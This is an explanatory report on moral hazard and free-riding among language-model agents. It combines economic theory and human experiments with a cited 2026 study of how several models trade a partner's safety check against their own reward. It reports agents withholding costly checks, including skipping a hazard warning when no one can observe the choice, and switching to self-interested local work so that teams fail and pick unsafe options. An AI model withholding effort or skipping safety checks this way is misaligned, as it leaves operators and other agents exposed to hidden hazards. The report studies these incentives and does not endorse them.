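# Withheld effort among language-model agents when the work is costly, hard to observe and benefits another party

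## Effort that costs one agent and helps another

Moral hazard is an incentive to supply too little effort, which arises when effort is costly to the one who makes it and hard for others to observe. Economists know it best from insurance and employment, but it can also arise among language-model agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose their next step, such as writing an answer, calling a tool or messaging another program. Suppose two such agents work in one software pipeline. One writes tests. The other is about to move a customer database to a new server, and the test-writing agent could first read the plan for the move and look for a step that would destroy data. Reading it takes several thousand tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, and by which its operator usually pays) and delays the tests. The pipeline stores only finished work, so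 if the agent skips the check and the plan is sound, nobody will find out. If the move destroys the database, nobody can tell whether the agent skipped the check or missed the fault.

An agent that inspects a plan, verifies a claim or flags a risk uses tokens, time and computing power, but the benefit often goes to another agent or to the system as a whole. These examples come from *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026), a preprint that supplies much of the direct evidence on withheld effort among language-model agents.

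### Cost, observability and the benefit to another

It is less clear how a language model bears a cost than how a worker does. The operator pays for the tokens and computing time, and the user has to wait for the answer. A cost changes what the agent does only if its instructions or training make the cost matter to its choices, for example through a token budget or training that rewarded it for finishing its own task quickly. Experimenters avoid this difficulty by subtracting the cost from the agent's score, and the final score is its payoff. In Malenfant's Dialogue Moral Hazard Game, an agent can make a query to uncover a hazard in another agent's case. A query costs 0.10 points in the standard setting, and the agent also gives up the chance to earn 0.35 points by answering a question of its own. The forgone reward is therefore most of the total cost of 0.45 points. The same is probably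 true of the test-writing agent, whose main cost is the work it could have done instead.

Paying for effort directly is the simplest remedy, but it doesn't work when effort is hard to observe. Kenneth Arrow's *The Economics of Agency* (1984), the standard account of this problem, calls effort the most typical "hidden action". Hidden effort causes trouble when the other party cannot see it directly and it influences the result without fully determining it. If it did fully determine the result, anyone could work backwards from the result to the effort. Otherwise, the other party can at best infer the effort from the result. For example, a patient cannot check whether a physician was as diligent as possible, and the outcome does not settle it either, because diligent physicians sometimes lose patients and careless ones sometimes see patients recover.

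*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) gives a small worked example of how much effort can fall when it is hidden. A repairman's effort sets the average time that a machine runs before it breaks down. If the owner could observe the effort, the best contract would require an effort of 1 (in the model's units) and pay a fixed wage. If the owner sees only how long the machine ran, the best available contract produces an effort of one half. The owner could get more effort by tying pay more closely to running time, but that would expose the repairman to more risk from bad luck, which he dislikes in the model. A repairman indifferent to risk could bear all of it, and the problem would disappear, so the loss in this example comes from the combination of hidden effort and aversion to risk. Observing effort is also not enough unless someone can reward or penalise it.

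An agent that received the whole benefit of a check would make it whenever the benefit exceeded the cost, whether or not anyone was observing. When most of the benefit goes to others, the agent may skip a check that would help the team. Suppose reading the database plan costs the test-writing agent 3 points and saves the team 10 points on average. If the agent receives a fifth of that saving, it gains 2 points at a cost of 3, so an agent guided by its own payoff will leave the plan unread, even though reading it would make the team 7 points better off. The fraction of the benefit that goes to the agent who bears the cost is its private share, written α. An incentive gap exists when the effort is worth more than its cost to the group but less than its cost to the agent. If α were one half, the check would bring the agent 5 points, and the gap would close without any change in the cost or in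 what others can observe.

### Hidden effort and hidden type

Economists distinguish moral hazard from a related problem, adverse selection, in which people cannot see what kind of party they are dealing with. Arrow's example is life insurance. Some customers know that they are likely to die young, but the company cannot identify them. If it charges everyone the same premium, high-risk customers buy more cover and low-risk customers buy less. The two problems differ largely in timing. *Moral Hazard* (1999) describes adverse selection as one party having an unseen type before the two sides agree on a contract, and moral hazard as that party taking an unseen action after they agree.

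In the pipeline, the test-writing agent may run on a small model that cannot recognise a destructive database command. This limitation is part of the agent's type, and the operator can discover it beforehand by giving the model a few faulty plans to read. The same test reveals little about hidden effort, because a model that finds every fault when asked may not look for faults when it has other work and nobody has asked it to.

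Arrow also describes a mixed case in which others can see an agent's action but cannot judge whether it was right, because only the agent has the information it acted on. For example, everyone can read a message from the test-writing agent that it found no fault, but they cannot judge the message without the evidence that only that agent had.

### A hired agent and a team

Most of the early theory concerns two parties, a principal and an agent. The agent, which can be a person, a firm or a program, chooses an action that affects both of them. The principal sets in advance how the agent's pay will depend on what the principal can observe. Arrow's examples include shareholders and managers, and landlords and tenant farmers. Some landlords take a share of the crop instead of a fixed rent, because a fixed rent would leave a poor tenant with all the risk of weather and price. With one principal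 and one agent, the principal cannot reliably infer effort from the result because luck also affects it.

In a team, by contrast, the members produce something jointly and divide the proceeds, and no outsider need be involved. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of notes on the theory, describes the problem as how to pay members who cannot observe each other's effort and see only the team's total output. Effort can stay hidden here even if luck plays no part. If five agents produce one combined output and it is low, the total alone does not show who caused the shortfall. In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), the economist Bengt Holmström, who also devised the repairman example, named free-riding, or taking a share of a common benefit without contributing to it, as one of the features that arise only with several agents.

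Real pipelines contain both principal-agent and team relations. The company that runs the agents is a principal that wants good work from each of them, and the agents are a team to the extent that their scores depend on a common result. Malenfant's game is of the team type, with fixed payoff rules and no principal who could change them during play.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes two cases. A group may produce the common good while a few members enjoy it without contributing, or the same incentives may stop the group from producing the good at all. The second case is still a free-rider problem, but no one is free-riding because there is no good to enjoy. For example, if no agent in the pipeline reads the database plan, none of them is exploiting the others.

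### Three games with a similar structure

Game theorists have studied the conflict between private payoff and common benefit in a few simple games, and results on language models are often described in the terms of those games. The central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each player, where no player can gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium is stable for this reason, but it may not be good for anyone.

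In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In a common version, both receive 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the other receives 0. Each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although both would prefer mutual cooperation. The game shows the incentive gap in its simplest form, but it doesn't involve lasting hidden effort, because a player who receives 0 knows at once that the other defected. Cooperation also raises the other player's payoff directly, whereas checking another agent's plan helps that agent only if the checker finds the fault and reports it correctly, and the other agent acts on the report.

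The public goods game extends the conflict to a group. *Some Classic Simultaneous-Move Games* gives a version with four players in which every dollar paid into a common pot doubles and the players split the pot equally. A contributor therefore gets back 50 cents of each dollar, while the group gets two dollars. If all four pay in a dollar, each ends with $2.00, but a player who keeps the dollar while the other three pay ends with $2.50. The game is close to the team problem with a private share of one quarter, except that players contribute money rather than work, so a contribution cannot fail through clumsiness or go unused. *Economic Games*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, reports that in many experiments with people, cooperation starts well but free-riding takes over after several rounds. It also reports that cooperation became stable when players could pay to punish individuals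 who had free-ridden in the previous round. Players cannot punish this way when effort is hidden, because they don't know who held back.

The stag hunt removes part of the conflict between the players' interests. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone, which is worth less but certain. It is an equilibrium for both to hunt the stag, because neither gains by leaving, and also for both to hunt hares, because a hunter who pursues the stag alone catches nothing. A hunter may choose hares because he doubts that the other will hunt the stag, but he has nothing to gain by exploiting a partner who does. Helping can have the same structure when a result depends on every member's effort, but the hunters soon learn who left, while withheld effort can be hard to observe.

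The cost of helping can determine which of these games a task resembles. Malenfant analyses the two-agent version of his game, assuming that every warning is truthful and that the recipient acts on it. He shows that the game has two equilibria, as in the stag hunt, when a query costs less than 0.15 points. When a query costs between 0.15 and 0.30 points, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, because both agents are still better off when both query than when neither does, but each gains by stopping.

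### Unwillingness, inability and mistrust

An agent may fail to send a warning because it is unwilling to help, because it is unable to, or because it is ready to do its part but not confident enough that the others will do theirs. A missing warning therefore does not show that the agent chose to keep its own reward.

The theory of moral hazard describes an unwilling agent, one that could make the effort and understands what it would achieve, but whose payoff favours other work. Calling a language model unwilling describes its pattern of choices under stated payoffs, not what it wants. Whether an agent is unwilling also depends on whose payoffs it counts. A prosocial agent, which gives weight to others' payoffs as well as its own, may read the plan even if doing so lowers its own payoff.

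Inability to cooperate is easy to mistake for unwillingness in a table of results. Mistral NeMo 12B, a medium-sized model with publicly available weights, never achieved joint success in Malenfant's standard tests, but only 7.4% of its output was in a format the game could accept, so Malenfant treats the result as a failure to follow the protocol. Gemma-2-2B, a small model, failed at a later step. It made the costly query at a rate of 77.8%, more often than most of the models tested, but the fact it obtained correctly reached the agent who needed it at a rate of only 9.2%.

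Mistrust can stop an agent from helping even when it is able to help and would be better off if everyone did. In the standard two-agent setting of Malenfant's game, an agent whose partner also queries gains 0.05 points by querying instead of doing its own work. If the partner does not query, the agent loses 0.45 points by querying. An agent can therefore expect to gain from querying only if it thinks its partner is more than 90% likely to query. At 80%, the expected result is a loss of 0.05 points. The threshold is this high because the team reward is all or nothing, and a task with partial credit would require less confidence.

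The three cases look alike from outside because no warning appears in any of them, so an experimenter has to change the situation to tell them apart. Setting the entire cost of helping to zero, including forgone reward, removes both the payoff reason for holding back and the risk created by an unreliable partner. An agent that still does not help is either unable to or unwilling for some reason other than cost, such as indifference to the other agent's result. Isolating mistrust requires a different change. In one experiment, Malenfant replaces the partner with a script that always queries, which removes the risk of relying on it. He also asks each model separately which of the two actions would give it the higher payoff, since an agent that has misread the payoffs can look unwilling.

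## Why team members supply too little effort

An agent that can help and trusts its partners may still withhold effort because its share of the benefit is too small. Holmstrom showed in 1982 that team members generally have this reason to hold back, however they divide what they produce. His model leaves out luck, so any shortfall comes from how the members share the output.

### A model of joint output

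A team has n members. Member i chooses an effort eᵢ ≥ 0 and bears a private cost cᵢ(eᵢ) that rises more steeply as effort increases. Together, the efforts produce an output Y, measured in money. Since efforts are hidden, pay can depend only on Y. In the simplest arrangement, member i receives a fixed share αᵢ of the output, and the shares add up to 1. The members agree on the shares, choose their efforts without seeing each other's choices, and then divide the output.

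Member i ends up with αᵢY − cᵢ(eᵢ). The total surplus is Y minus all members' costs, and efforts are efficient if they maximize it. Efficiency doesn't depend on how the money is divided, because if other efforts gave a larger surplus, the members could divide the extra so that all of them gained.

Now suppose member i works slightly harder. Output rises at the rate ∂Y/∂eᵢ, the marginal output of the effort, and the member's cost rises at the rate cᵢ′(eᵢ), its marginal cost. In these terms, an incentive gap exists when

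αᵢ · ∂Y/∂eᵢ < cᵢ′(eᵢ) < ∂Y/∂eᵢ.

A member that maximizes its own payoff stops adding effort where αᵢ · ∂Y/∂eᵢ = cᵢ′(eᵢ). The efficient level of effort is higher, where ∂Y/∂eᵢ = cᵢ′(eᵢ), and the team loses the effort between the two levels.

Suppose n members share the output equally, the output is the sum of their efforts, and effort e costs the member who supplies it e²/2. One more unit of effort adds 1 to the output and has a marginal cost of e, so the efficient effort is 1. Each member receives only 1/n of what their effort adds, so they choose an effort of 1/n. This is their best choice whatever the others do, so greater trust among the members would not change it.

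If all n members supply effort 1/n, total output is 1 however large the team is. Their costs add up to 1/(2n), which leaves a surplus of 1 − 1/(2n). With efficient effort, the surplus would be n/2.

| Members | Effort of each | Surplus reached | Efficient surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 5 |

Going from two members to ten adds only 0.2 to the team's total surplus. Each member of the team of ten ends up with 0.095, while a person who worked alone and kept all the output would have 0.5. People would form such a team only if working together made them more productive, and the example doesn't include that gain.

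Unequal shares reduce the surplus further in this model. Member i chooses an effort equal to its share, αᵢ, so the surplus is 1 minus half the sum of the squared shares, which is largest when the shares are equal. If one of two members receives all the output, that member works efficiently and the other does nothing, so the surplus is 0.5 instead of the 0.75 they would produce with equal shares.

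### Why no division of the output works

A team could use a more elaborate rule than fixed shares. Let sᵢ(Y) be the amount that member i receives when the output is Y. This amount can rise quickly over some range of output, or be negative, in which case the member pays a fine. The only restriction is that the team pays out exactly what it produces, so that the amounts sᵢ(Y) add up to Y at every level of output. For rules that are differentiable, meaning that they have no jumps or kinks, the proof takes a few lines:

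1. Efficient effort requires ∂Y/∂eᵢ = cᵢ′(eᵢ) for every member.
2. A member will choose that effort only if sᵢ′(Y) · ∂Y/∂eᵢ = cᵢ′(eᵢ), where sᵢ′(Y) is the part of one more unit of output that goes to member i.
3. Both conditions can hold only if sᵢ′(Y) = 1 for every member, so the marginal shares add up to n.
4. The payments add up to Y at every level of output, so the marginal shares must add up to 1. With two or more members, that is a contradiction.

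Each member would have to receive the whole of the last unit of output, but only one of them can receive all of it.

Holmstrom's theorem also covers pay rules with jumps, such as a bonus for reaching a target. Suppose a team of five is working at the efficient level, and one member slackens slightly, which lowers output by 1 point. The effort saved is worth about 1 point to that member, so deterring it takes a pay cut of at least about 1 point. Since nobody knows who slackened, the rule has to cut everyone's pay by that much, or about 5 points in total. But output has fallen by only 1 point, so a team that pays out exactly what it produces can cut total pay by only 1 point.

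The theorem applies when members can adjust their effort in small steps and output changes smoothly with effort. It doesn't rule out efficient behaviour when the choice is all or nothing. Reading the database plan was an all-or-nothing choice, and a private share of one half was enough to make it worthwhile. The theorem also concerns money. A trainer who scores several agents on a shared result can give each of them full credit because scores, unlike payments, don't have to add up to a fixed total.

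### Group penalties

The usual ways around the theorem are to pay out a total that differs from what the team produces, or to base pay on something besides the output. Anyone writing contracts that divide a fixed sum among language-model agents has the same options.

Group penalties break the budget, meaning that the members don't always receive the whole output. In the two-member example, such a scheme could pay each member 1 if the output reaches 2 and nothing if it falls short. When both supply an effort of 1, the output is 2 and each keeps 0.5 after the cost of effort. A member who worked any less would lose the payment and end up with at most 0, so efficient effort is now an equilibrium. However, the scheme requires the members to give up the entire output if it falls even slightly short, for example at 1.9.

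The same rule has other equilibria. In one, neither member works, because a member working alone would need an effort of 2, at a cost of 2, to earn a bonus of 1. In another, the members supply efforts of 1.4 and 0.6, because the harder-working member's cost of 0.98 is just below the bonus. A group penalty can therefore leave one member doing much of the other's work.

The threat to destroy the output is also hard to believe, because once an output of 1.9 exists, both members would rather split it. They could promise in advance to give the output to an outsider if it falls short, but the outsider would then profit from a shortfall and might pay one of them to cause it.

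Rasmusen (1987) showed in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* that Holmstrom's penalties do not generally produce efficient effort when team members are risk-averse. He proposed a "massacre" contract, which fines all but one member after a low result and balances the budget by giving the fines to the member it spares. This contract can achieve efficient effort under a wider range of conditions than any other budget-balancing rule. Holmstrom's theorem does not rule it out because the theorem assumes risk-neutral members.

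### A monitor who keeps what is left

Ten years before Holmstrom's theorem, Alchian and Demsetz (*Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization*, 1972) proposed that someone should watch the members work. Their example is two men lifting heavy cargo into trucks. The weight loaded in a day does not show how much each man contributed, but an observer can notice clues, such as how quickly a man moves to the next piece, how many cigarette breaks he takes and whether the load tilts towards his side.

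A monitor can also shirk, so Alchian and Demsetz propose giving the monitor whatever remains after the team has paid its members agreed amounts. This residual claimant bears the loss if the members slacken unnoticed. The monitor also needs the power to change one member's contract, or dismiss that member, without dissolving the team. They regard this combination of rights as the defining feature of the classical firm. According to Holmstrom and Milgrom, economists later rejected that account of why firms exist, but the case for giving a monitor the residual does not depend on it.

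They considered whether competition could replace a monitor, with outsiders offering to take a shirking member's place for less pay. But outsiders would need to know which teams had a shirker, and that information is missing. A replacement working for less pay would also have at least as much reason to shirk as the person replaced.

Monitoring takes resources, so some shirking remains even under a good monitor. Alchian and Demsetz give the example of university staff who use office telephones and paper for private purposes, because finding the person responsible each time would cost more than it saved. Monitoring is harder still when a monitor can learn little about the work by watching the worker. A foreman can direct dock workers without loading the truck himself, but someone directing a lawyer in detail would have to prepare much of the case. Similarly, to know whether an agent checked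 another agent's plan carefully, a monitor may have to repeat the check. Alchian and Demsetz expect profit sharing for work of this kind in small teams, where each member still bears a sizeable part of any loss they cause.

### Paying for signals of effort

A principal can base pay on an imperfect sign of effort instead of watching the work. Holmstrom (1979) derived the exact condition under which such a signal improves on a contract that depends on the result alone. Roughly, the signal must contain information about effort that the result does not. In his repairman example, a record of the parts replaced would meet this condition even with occasional mistakes, because it can show that an early breakdown followed a proper service and was probably bad luck. A second clock on the same machine would not meet the condition, because it would add no information beyond the first.

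Holmstrom applied similar reasoning to competition between agents. If two agents face the same slow server, a principal can compare their results to separate effort from shared bad luck, and set their pay accordingly. He concluded that "Competition per se is worthless" and that comparisons are useful only for the information they provide.

Signals usually cover only part of the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an agent who divides limited attention among several tasks. The agent's burden depends on total attention, so giving more to one task makes it harder to give more to any other. If pay rises with performance on one task, the agent shifts attention to it from the rest.

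Their main example is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drop creative thinking and written expression to concentrate on what the tests covered. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina was even caught giving pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating. Piece rates in factories raise the same problem, since they can encourage workers to produce more at the expense of quality or to neglect the machines they share.

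The harder one task is to measure, the weaker the incentives should be on any task that competes with it for attention. In some cases the best contract is a fixed wage, even though the employer can measure part of the work well. A fixed wage can be best only if the agent is willing to do some work without extra pay, and the team model leaves out this willingness.

Holmstrom and Milgrom offer two other remedies. The employer can restrict competing activities, so that the worker gives up less by doing the neglected task, or can give one worker the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another worker the rest. In the earlier software pipeline, a bonus for each finished test would draw the test-writing agent further from the database plan. Another agent that only reads plans would not have that distraction, but its care would still be hard to measure.

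### What people did in the laboratory

These models assume that people care only about their own pay and effort. Nalbantian and Schotter (1997), in *Productivity Under Group Incentives*, tested several of the schemes on students at New York University. In groups of six, each student chose an effort e between 0 and 100, at a cost of e²/100. The computer added up the efforts, added a random number between −40 and 40, and multiplied the total by 1.5 to give the group's revenue. The students saw their own effort and the group's output but not the other members' efforts.

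When the six shared revenue equally, the efficient effort was 75 and the equilibrium effort was 12.5, one sixth as much, as in the quadratic example. In the 33 groups that began with this scheme, average effort fell from 34.86 in the first round to 18.63 in the twenty-fifth. It started at almost three times the equilibrium level and stayed above it, but most of the gap had closed by the end.

Group penalties performed badly. Nalbantian and Schotter set the target at the output a group would produce if every member chose the efficient effort level of 75. A group that reached the target shared all the revenue; otherwise, each member received about 1 point. Efficient effort was an equilibrium, but output typically collapsed once a group had missed the target often enough. Members had little reason to persist, since even a fully efficient group would miss the target about half the time through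 bad luck. The expected payoff at the efficient equilibrium was only 3.5 points, against 17.18 at the low-effort equilibrium of plain revenue sharing. Luck was not the full explanation, because penalties still did worse than competition between teams in further sessions with a lower target or no random element.

In the competition, two groups of six kept their own revenue, and the group with the lower output paid 360 points to the other. This produced higher average output than any of the target schemes. Holmstrom saw only one use for competition, which was to filter out shared luck. Comparing the groups could not do that here because their random numbers were independent. His result is still compatible with the experiment's, because he compared competition with the best possible contract, and the target schemes in the laboratory fell far short of that in practice.

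Nalbantian and Schotter also tested individual inspection. Workers received 112.5 points, or 18.75 if an inspection found their effort below 75. Working at 75 is worthwhile only if the chance of inspection exceeds 60%. At a 70% chance, median effort was at the efficient level. At 30%, it was close to zero among people who had experienced the higher rate and somewhat more erratic among those who had not. Only 30 people took part, but the results suggest that occasional inspection may achieve very little.

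Contributions in public goods games fall over time, as effort does under revenue sharing. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000) cites a survey of 12 earlier experiments in which people at first contributed an average of 40 to 60% of their money. In the final period, 73% of the 1,042 participants contributed nothing.

*Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) attributes the decline in contributions to people who are willing to contribute when others do, but want to contribute somewhat less than the others. If everyone gives 90% of the previous round's average, a group that starts at an average of 10 tokens will be below 4 by the tenth round, even though no member set out to give nothing.

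Fehr and Gächter's own experiment gave members a way to respond to free-riders directly. They put 112 students in Zurich into groups of four, with 20 tokens each per period. Every token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to each member. In one condition, members then saw what each of the others had contributed and could pay to reduce their earnings. The first punishment point cost 1 token and took away 10% of the target's earnings for that period, and further points cost progressively more. The working-paper version, Fehr and Gächter (1999), gives these average contributions out of 20 tokens:

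| Groups | All periods, no punishment | All periods, punishment | Final period, no punishment | Final period, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New members each period | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same members throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

People often paid to punish others in their group, and those who fell furthest below the others' average contribution received the most punishment points. People who cared only about money would never pay to punish, least of all in groups that changed every period, where they had almost no chance of meeting the same person again. They would also contribute nothing in any of these conditions. Among groups that stayed together, 82.5% of members contributed all 20 tokens in the final period with punishment, and 53% contributed nothing in the final period without it.

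Members had to see individual contributions to single out free-riders, but seeing them does not seem to explain the increase in contributions by itself. Fehr and Gächter ran two further sessions in which members could see each other's contributions but could not punish, and members contributed no more than when they saw only the group total.

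## How agents respond to the cost and to their share of the benefit

In Malenfant's Dialogue Moral Hazard Game, the cost of helping and the helper's share of the benefit are numbers in the rules, so an experimenter can change either one separately. In one set of experiments, he raised the cost while models played the whole game. In another, he replaced the partner with a script and varied the agent's private share. In both, he tested five unadapted models, meaning released models without further training or specially optimised prompts for the game: GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 from Anthropic, Muse Spark 1.1 from Meta, and Nemotron-3 Ultra, a large NVIDIA model with publicly available weights. Some models behaved very differently in the two settings.

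### Raising the cost of a query

Each agent first chooses between a query and the local action, which is its own question worth 0.35. It then makes a final choice in its own case among options with visible values. A hidden hazard makes one option unsafe, and the agent's partner can find out which one by querying and pass on a warning. The correct choice is the most valuable safe option, and it earns 0.15. If both final choices are correct, the team succeeds and both agents receive another 0.50. Malenfant tried nine query costs, and each model played 45 episodes, or complete games, at each cost. The table gives the percentage of first decisions that were queries.

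| Query cost | Sol | Opus 4.8 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Nemotron-3 Ultra | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 76.7 | 48.9 | 55.6 |
| 0.05 | 100.0 | 96.7 | 58.9 | 42.2 | 27.8 |
| 0.10 | 98.9 | 90.0 | 47.8 | 38.9 | 26.7 |
| 0.15 | 98.9 | 86.7 | 52.2 | 35.6 | 5.6 |
| 0.20 | 77.8 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 31.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.25 | 80.0 | 55.6 | 41.1 | 24.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.30 | 70.0 | 45.6 | 7.8 | 20.0 | 1.1 |
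| 0.35 | 44.4 | 35.6 | 2.2 | 25.6 | 1.1 |
| 0.40 | 4.4 | 13.3 | 3.3 | 24.4 | 0.0 |

The equilibrium analysis gives two cost thresholds against which to compare the agents' behaviour. Above 0.15, an agent no longer gains by querying, even if its partner queries. Above 0.30, both agents do better if neither queries. Malenfant used two hand-written programs to check that the game works this way. The program that maximised its own payoff queried at a cost of 0.10 but not at 0.20, while the one that maximised total reward still queried at 0.20 but had stopped by 0.35.

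Sol and Opus behaved more like the second program. At a cost of 0.20, an agent whose partner queries earns 0.45 by querying and 0.50 by working locally, yet Sol queried in 77.8% of decisions and Opus in 53.3%. At 0.35, both agents earn slightly less if they both query than if they both work locally, but Sol still queried in 44.4% of decisions. By 0.40, both models had mostly switched to local work, with Sol earning the local reward in 94.4% of cases and Opus in 86.7%. Their output stayed valid at every cost.

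The switch hurt the team. At a cost of 0.40, Sol chose the unsafe option in 95.6% of its final choices, and neither model's teams ever succeeded. Team success fell faster than querying because a team normally needs two queries to succeed. At a cost of 0.20, Opus queried about half the time, but its teams succeeded in only 28.9% of episodes, roughly the rate expected if two agents each decided independently whether to query.

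Muse's decline is harder to interpret because most of its agents stopped producing valid output as the cost rose. The share with valid output fell from 72.2% at a cost of zero to 3.3% at 0.40, and Muse earned no local reward at any cost. The scoring program counts a missing or unreadable first action as a local action, so the query rate does not distinguish an agent that produced nothing usable from one that declined to help. Nemotron has a milder version of the same problem. Its querying halved, but its share of agents with valid output also fell, from 68.9% to 43.3%, and its local reward did not rise.

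Small changes in these curves mean little, because query rates vary between runs of the same setting. Several of Malenfant's experiments repeat the standard setting, which has a query cost of 0.10. Nemotron queried at rates of 44.4%, 38.9%, 27.8% and 36.7% in four runs of it, and Muse's rate ranged from 37.8% to 51.1% in three. The falls for Sol, Opus and Fable are much larger than this variation.

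Fable had already mostly switched to local work at a cost of 0.15, where it queried in 5.6% of decisions, compared with 55.6% at no cost. The agents chose this switch, since nearly all of their first actions were either queries or correct local answers. About half of the agents produced invalid output at some point, but mostly after the first step. Fable's teams never succeeded at any cost level.

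Malenfant judges Fable's switch far too early against the 0.30 yardstick and sees no evidence of a calibrated payoff comparison. The switch fits the private yardstick of 0.15 much better. When querying costs nothing, an agent that maximises its own payoff should query only if it is at least 70% confident in its partner. The required confidence rises to 80% at a cost of 0.05 and 90% at 0.10, and at 0.15 the agent must be completely certain. Fable's querying declined over this same range of costs. A self-interested agent with doubts about its partner would produce a similar curve, but the curve alone cannot show that Fable reasoned this way.

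### Larger rewards and larger teams

If Fable switched early because of its private payoff, raising the team reward should bring it back to querying, but at a higher reward than Sol and Opus need. Malenfant varied the team reward from 0 to 1.00 and kept the query cost at 0.10. Two agents do better by both querying than by both working locally once the reward exceeds 0.30, but an agent whose partner queries has a private incentive to query too only when the reward is at least 0.45.

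Sol never queried at a team reward of 0.20, but it queried in 66.7% of decisions at 0.30, 90.0% at 0.40, and all of them at 0.50 and above. Opus rose from 33.3% at 0.30 to 88.9% at 0.40. Both were therefore querying in most decisions before it was in their private interest. Fable queried in 3.3% of decisions at 0.40, 20.0% at 0.50 and 67.8% at 0.80, where an agent needs only 56% confidence in its partner to make querying worthwhile for itself. The three models rank in the same order as in the cost experiment. Fable's teams again never succeeded, so its extra queries achieved little.

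Muse's and Nemotron's choices tracked the team reward less closely. Muse queried in 17.8% of decisions with no team reward and 47.8% when the reward was 1.00, with a peak in between. Nemotron's query rate rose from 17.8% to 56.7%, while the rate at which it chose the local reward fell from 54.4% to 12.2%. Nemotron's response to the team reward is easier to interpret than its response to the cost because it switched from one task to the other as the reward rose.

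In the quadratic example of joint production, each member's effort shrank with team size because its share of the output shrank. Here each agent receives 0.50 when the team succeeds, whether the team has two agents or ten. A larger team still weakens the incentive to query, because the team succeeds only if every agent queries. An agent with one partner needs to be 90% confident that the partner will query, and an agent in a team of ten needs to be about 98.8% confident in each of its nine partners.

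| Agents | Sol: queries | Sol: team success | Opus 4.8: queries | Opus 4.8: team success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 90.0 | 77.8 |
| 3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.1 | 31.1 |
| 5 | 97.3 | 86.7 | 38.2 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 96.0 | 68.9 | 14.7 | 0.0 |

Opus stopped querying as the team grew and took the local reward instead, though its output remained valid throughout. Its payoff for success was the same in every team, so a smaller private share cannot explain the drop in querying. Growing doubt about its partners could explain it, but so could the additional text the model has to read in a game with ten cases.

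Sol kept querying, and its teams failed more often only because ten agents had more chances to fail. If each agent is right 96% of the time and errors are independent, all ten are right in 66.5% of episodes, close to the observed 68.9%. Querying did not maximize an agent's own expected reward. If the other nine each query 96% of the time, the probability that all of them do so is about 69%. The expected value of the team reward is then about 0.35, less than the 0.45 an agent gives up to pursue it.

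Nemotron's query rate stayed between 36.5% and 50.0% at every team size, but its teams of more than three agents rarely succeeded because success required many moderately likely events to all happen. Muse's query rate fell from 47.8% to 17.6%, and its valid output fell with it. Malenfant did not run this experiment on Fable.

### Isolating the private share

In the full game, an agent's choice depends on its payoff, its guess about its partner and its ability to follow the protocol. Malenfant removes the guess by using a scripted partner that always queries and passes on a correct warning. The agent under test therefore makes a correct final choice whatever it did first. The team succeeds if that agent queries but fails if it works locally, because the partner then chooses the unsafe option.

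Team success is worth 1.00 across the pair. The tested agent receives the fraction α, its private share, and the partner receives the rest. With a query cost of k, the two actions pay the agent:

- Query: 0.15 + α − k
- Local action: 0.15 + 0.35 = 0.50

The gain from querying is therefore α − 0.35 − k, and the agent is indifferent when

α* = 0.35 + k.

The agent gains from a query above this boundary and loses by helping below it. Changing α moves credit between the two agents without changing the total.

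An incentive gap arises, for example, when an agent's share of the team reward is 0.40 and the query cost is 0.10. The agent earns 0.15 + 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.45 by querying, which is 0.05 less than it earns from the local action. But the query produces a team reward of 1.00 at a total cost of 0.45, including the forgone local reward, so the pair gains at least 0.55. The partner also earns 0.15 for its own correct choice.

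Malenfant tested 67 combinations of cost and share of the benefit and collected 45 decisions for each, or 3,015 per model. He also asked each model 1,005 separate questions about which action would give it the higher payoff. The table shows the percentage of decisions in which the models queried and the percentage of the payoff questions they answered correctly.

| Model | All cases below the boundary | 0.05 below | At the boundary | 0.05 above | Payoff questions correct |
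|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 0.0 | 0.0 | 68.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 99.8 | 99.7 |
| Opus 4.8 | 46.3 | 14.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 70.2 | 66.9 | 79.3 | 99.3 | 100.0 |
| Fable 5 | 97.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

For each cost, Malenfant estimated the share at which a model's query rate crosses 50% and compared it with the predicted boundary. The average error was 0.013 for Sol, 0.024 for Nemotron and 0.030 for Opus. At a cost of 0.10, the predicted boundary is 0.45, and the estimates were 0.438, 0.474 and 0.421, respectively.

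These errors should not be used to rank the models, because the shares tested around the boundary were 0.05 apart and the estimate interpolates between them. A model that followed its payoff perfectly and took the local action at every exact tie would get an error of 0.025, almost exactly Nemotron's result, because its switch falls between two tested values. Sol's error is smaller mainly because it sometimes queried and sometimes worked locally when the two actions had equal payoffs. The reliable finding is that both models switched almost completely within 0.05 of the boundary, on both sides, at nine costs.

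Opus also switched sharply near the boundary, but it queried more often when its share was zero (about 67% of decisions) than just below the boundary (14.8%), even though a query at zero share brought it nothing and cost it at least 0.35. An agent that gave a fixed weight to its partner's payoff would show the reverse pattern, unless it valued that payoff above its own, because moving credit from itself to the partner would make querying less attractive. Opus seems to have followed its own payoff when little was at stake and set it aside when its interests conflicted more with its partner's.

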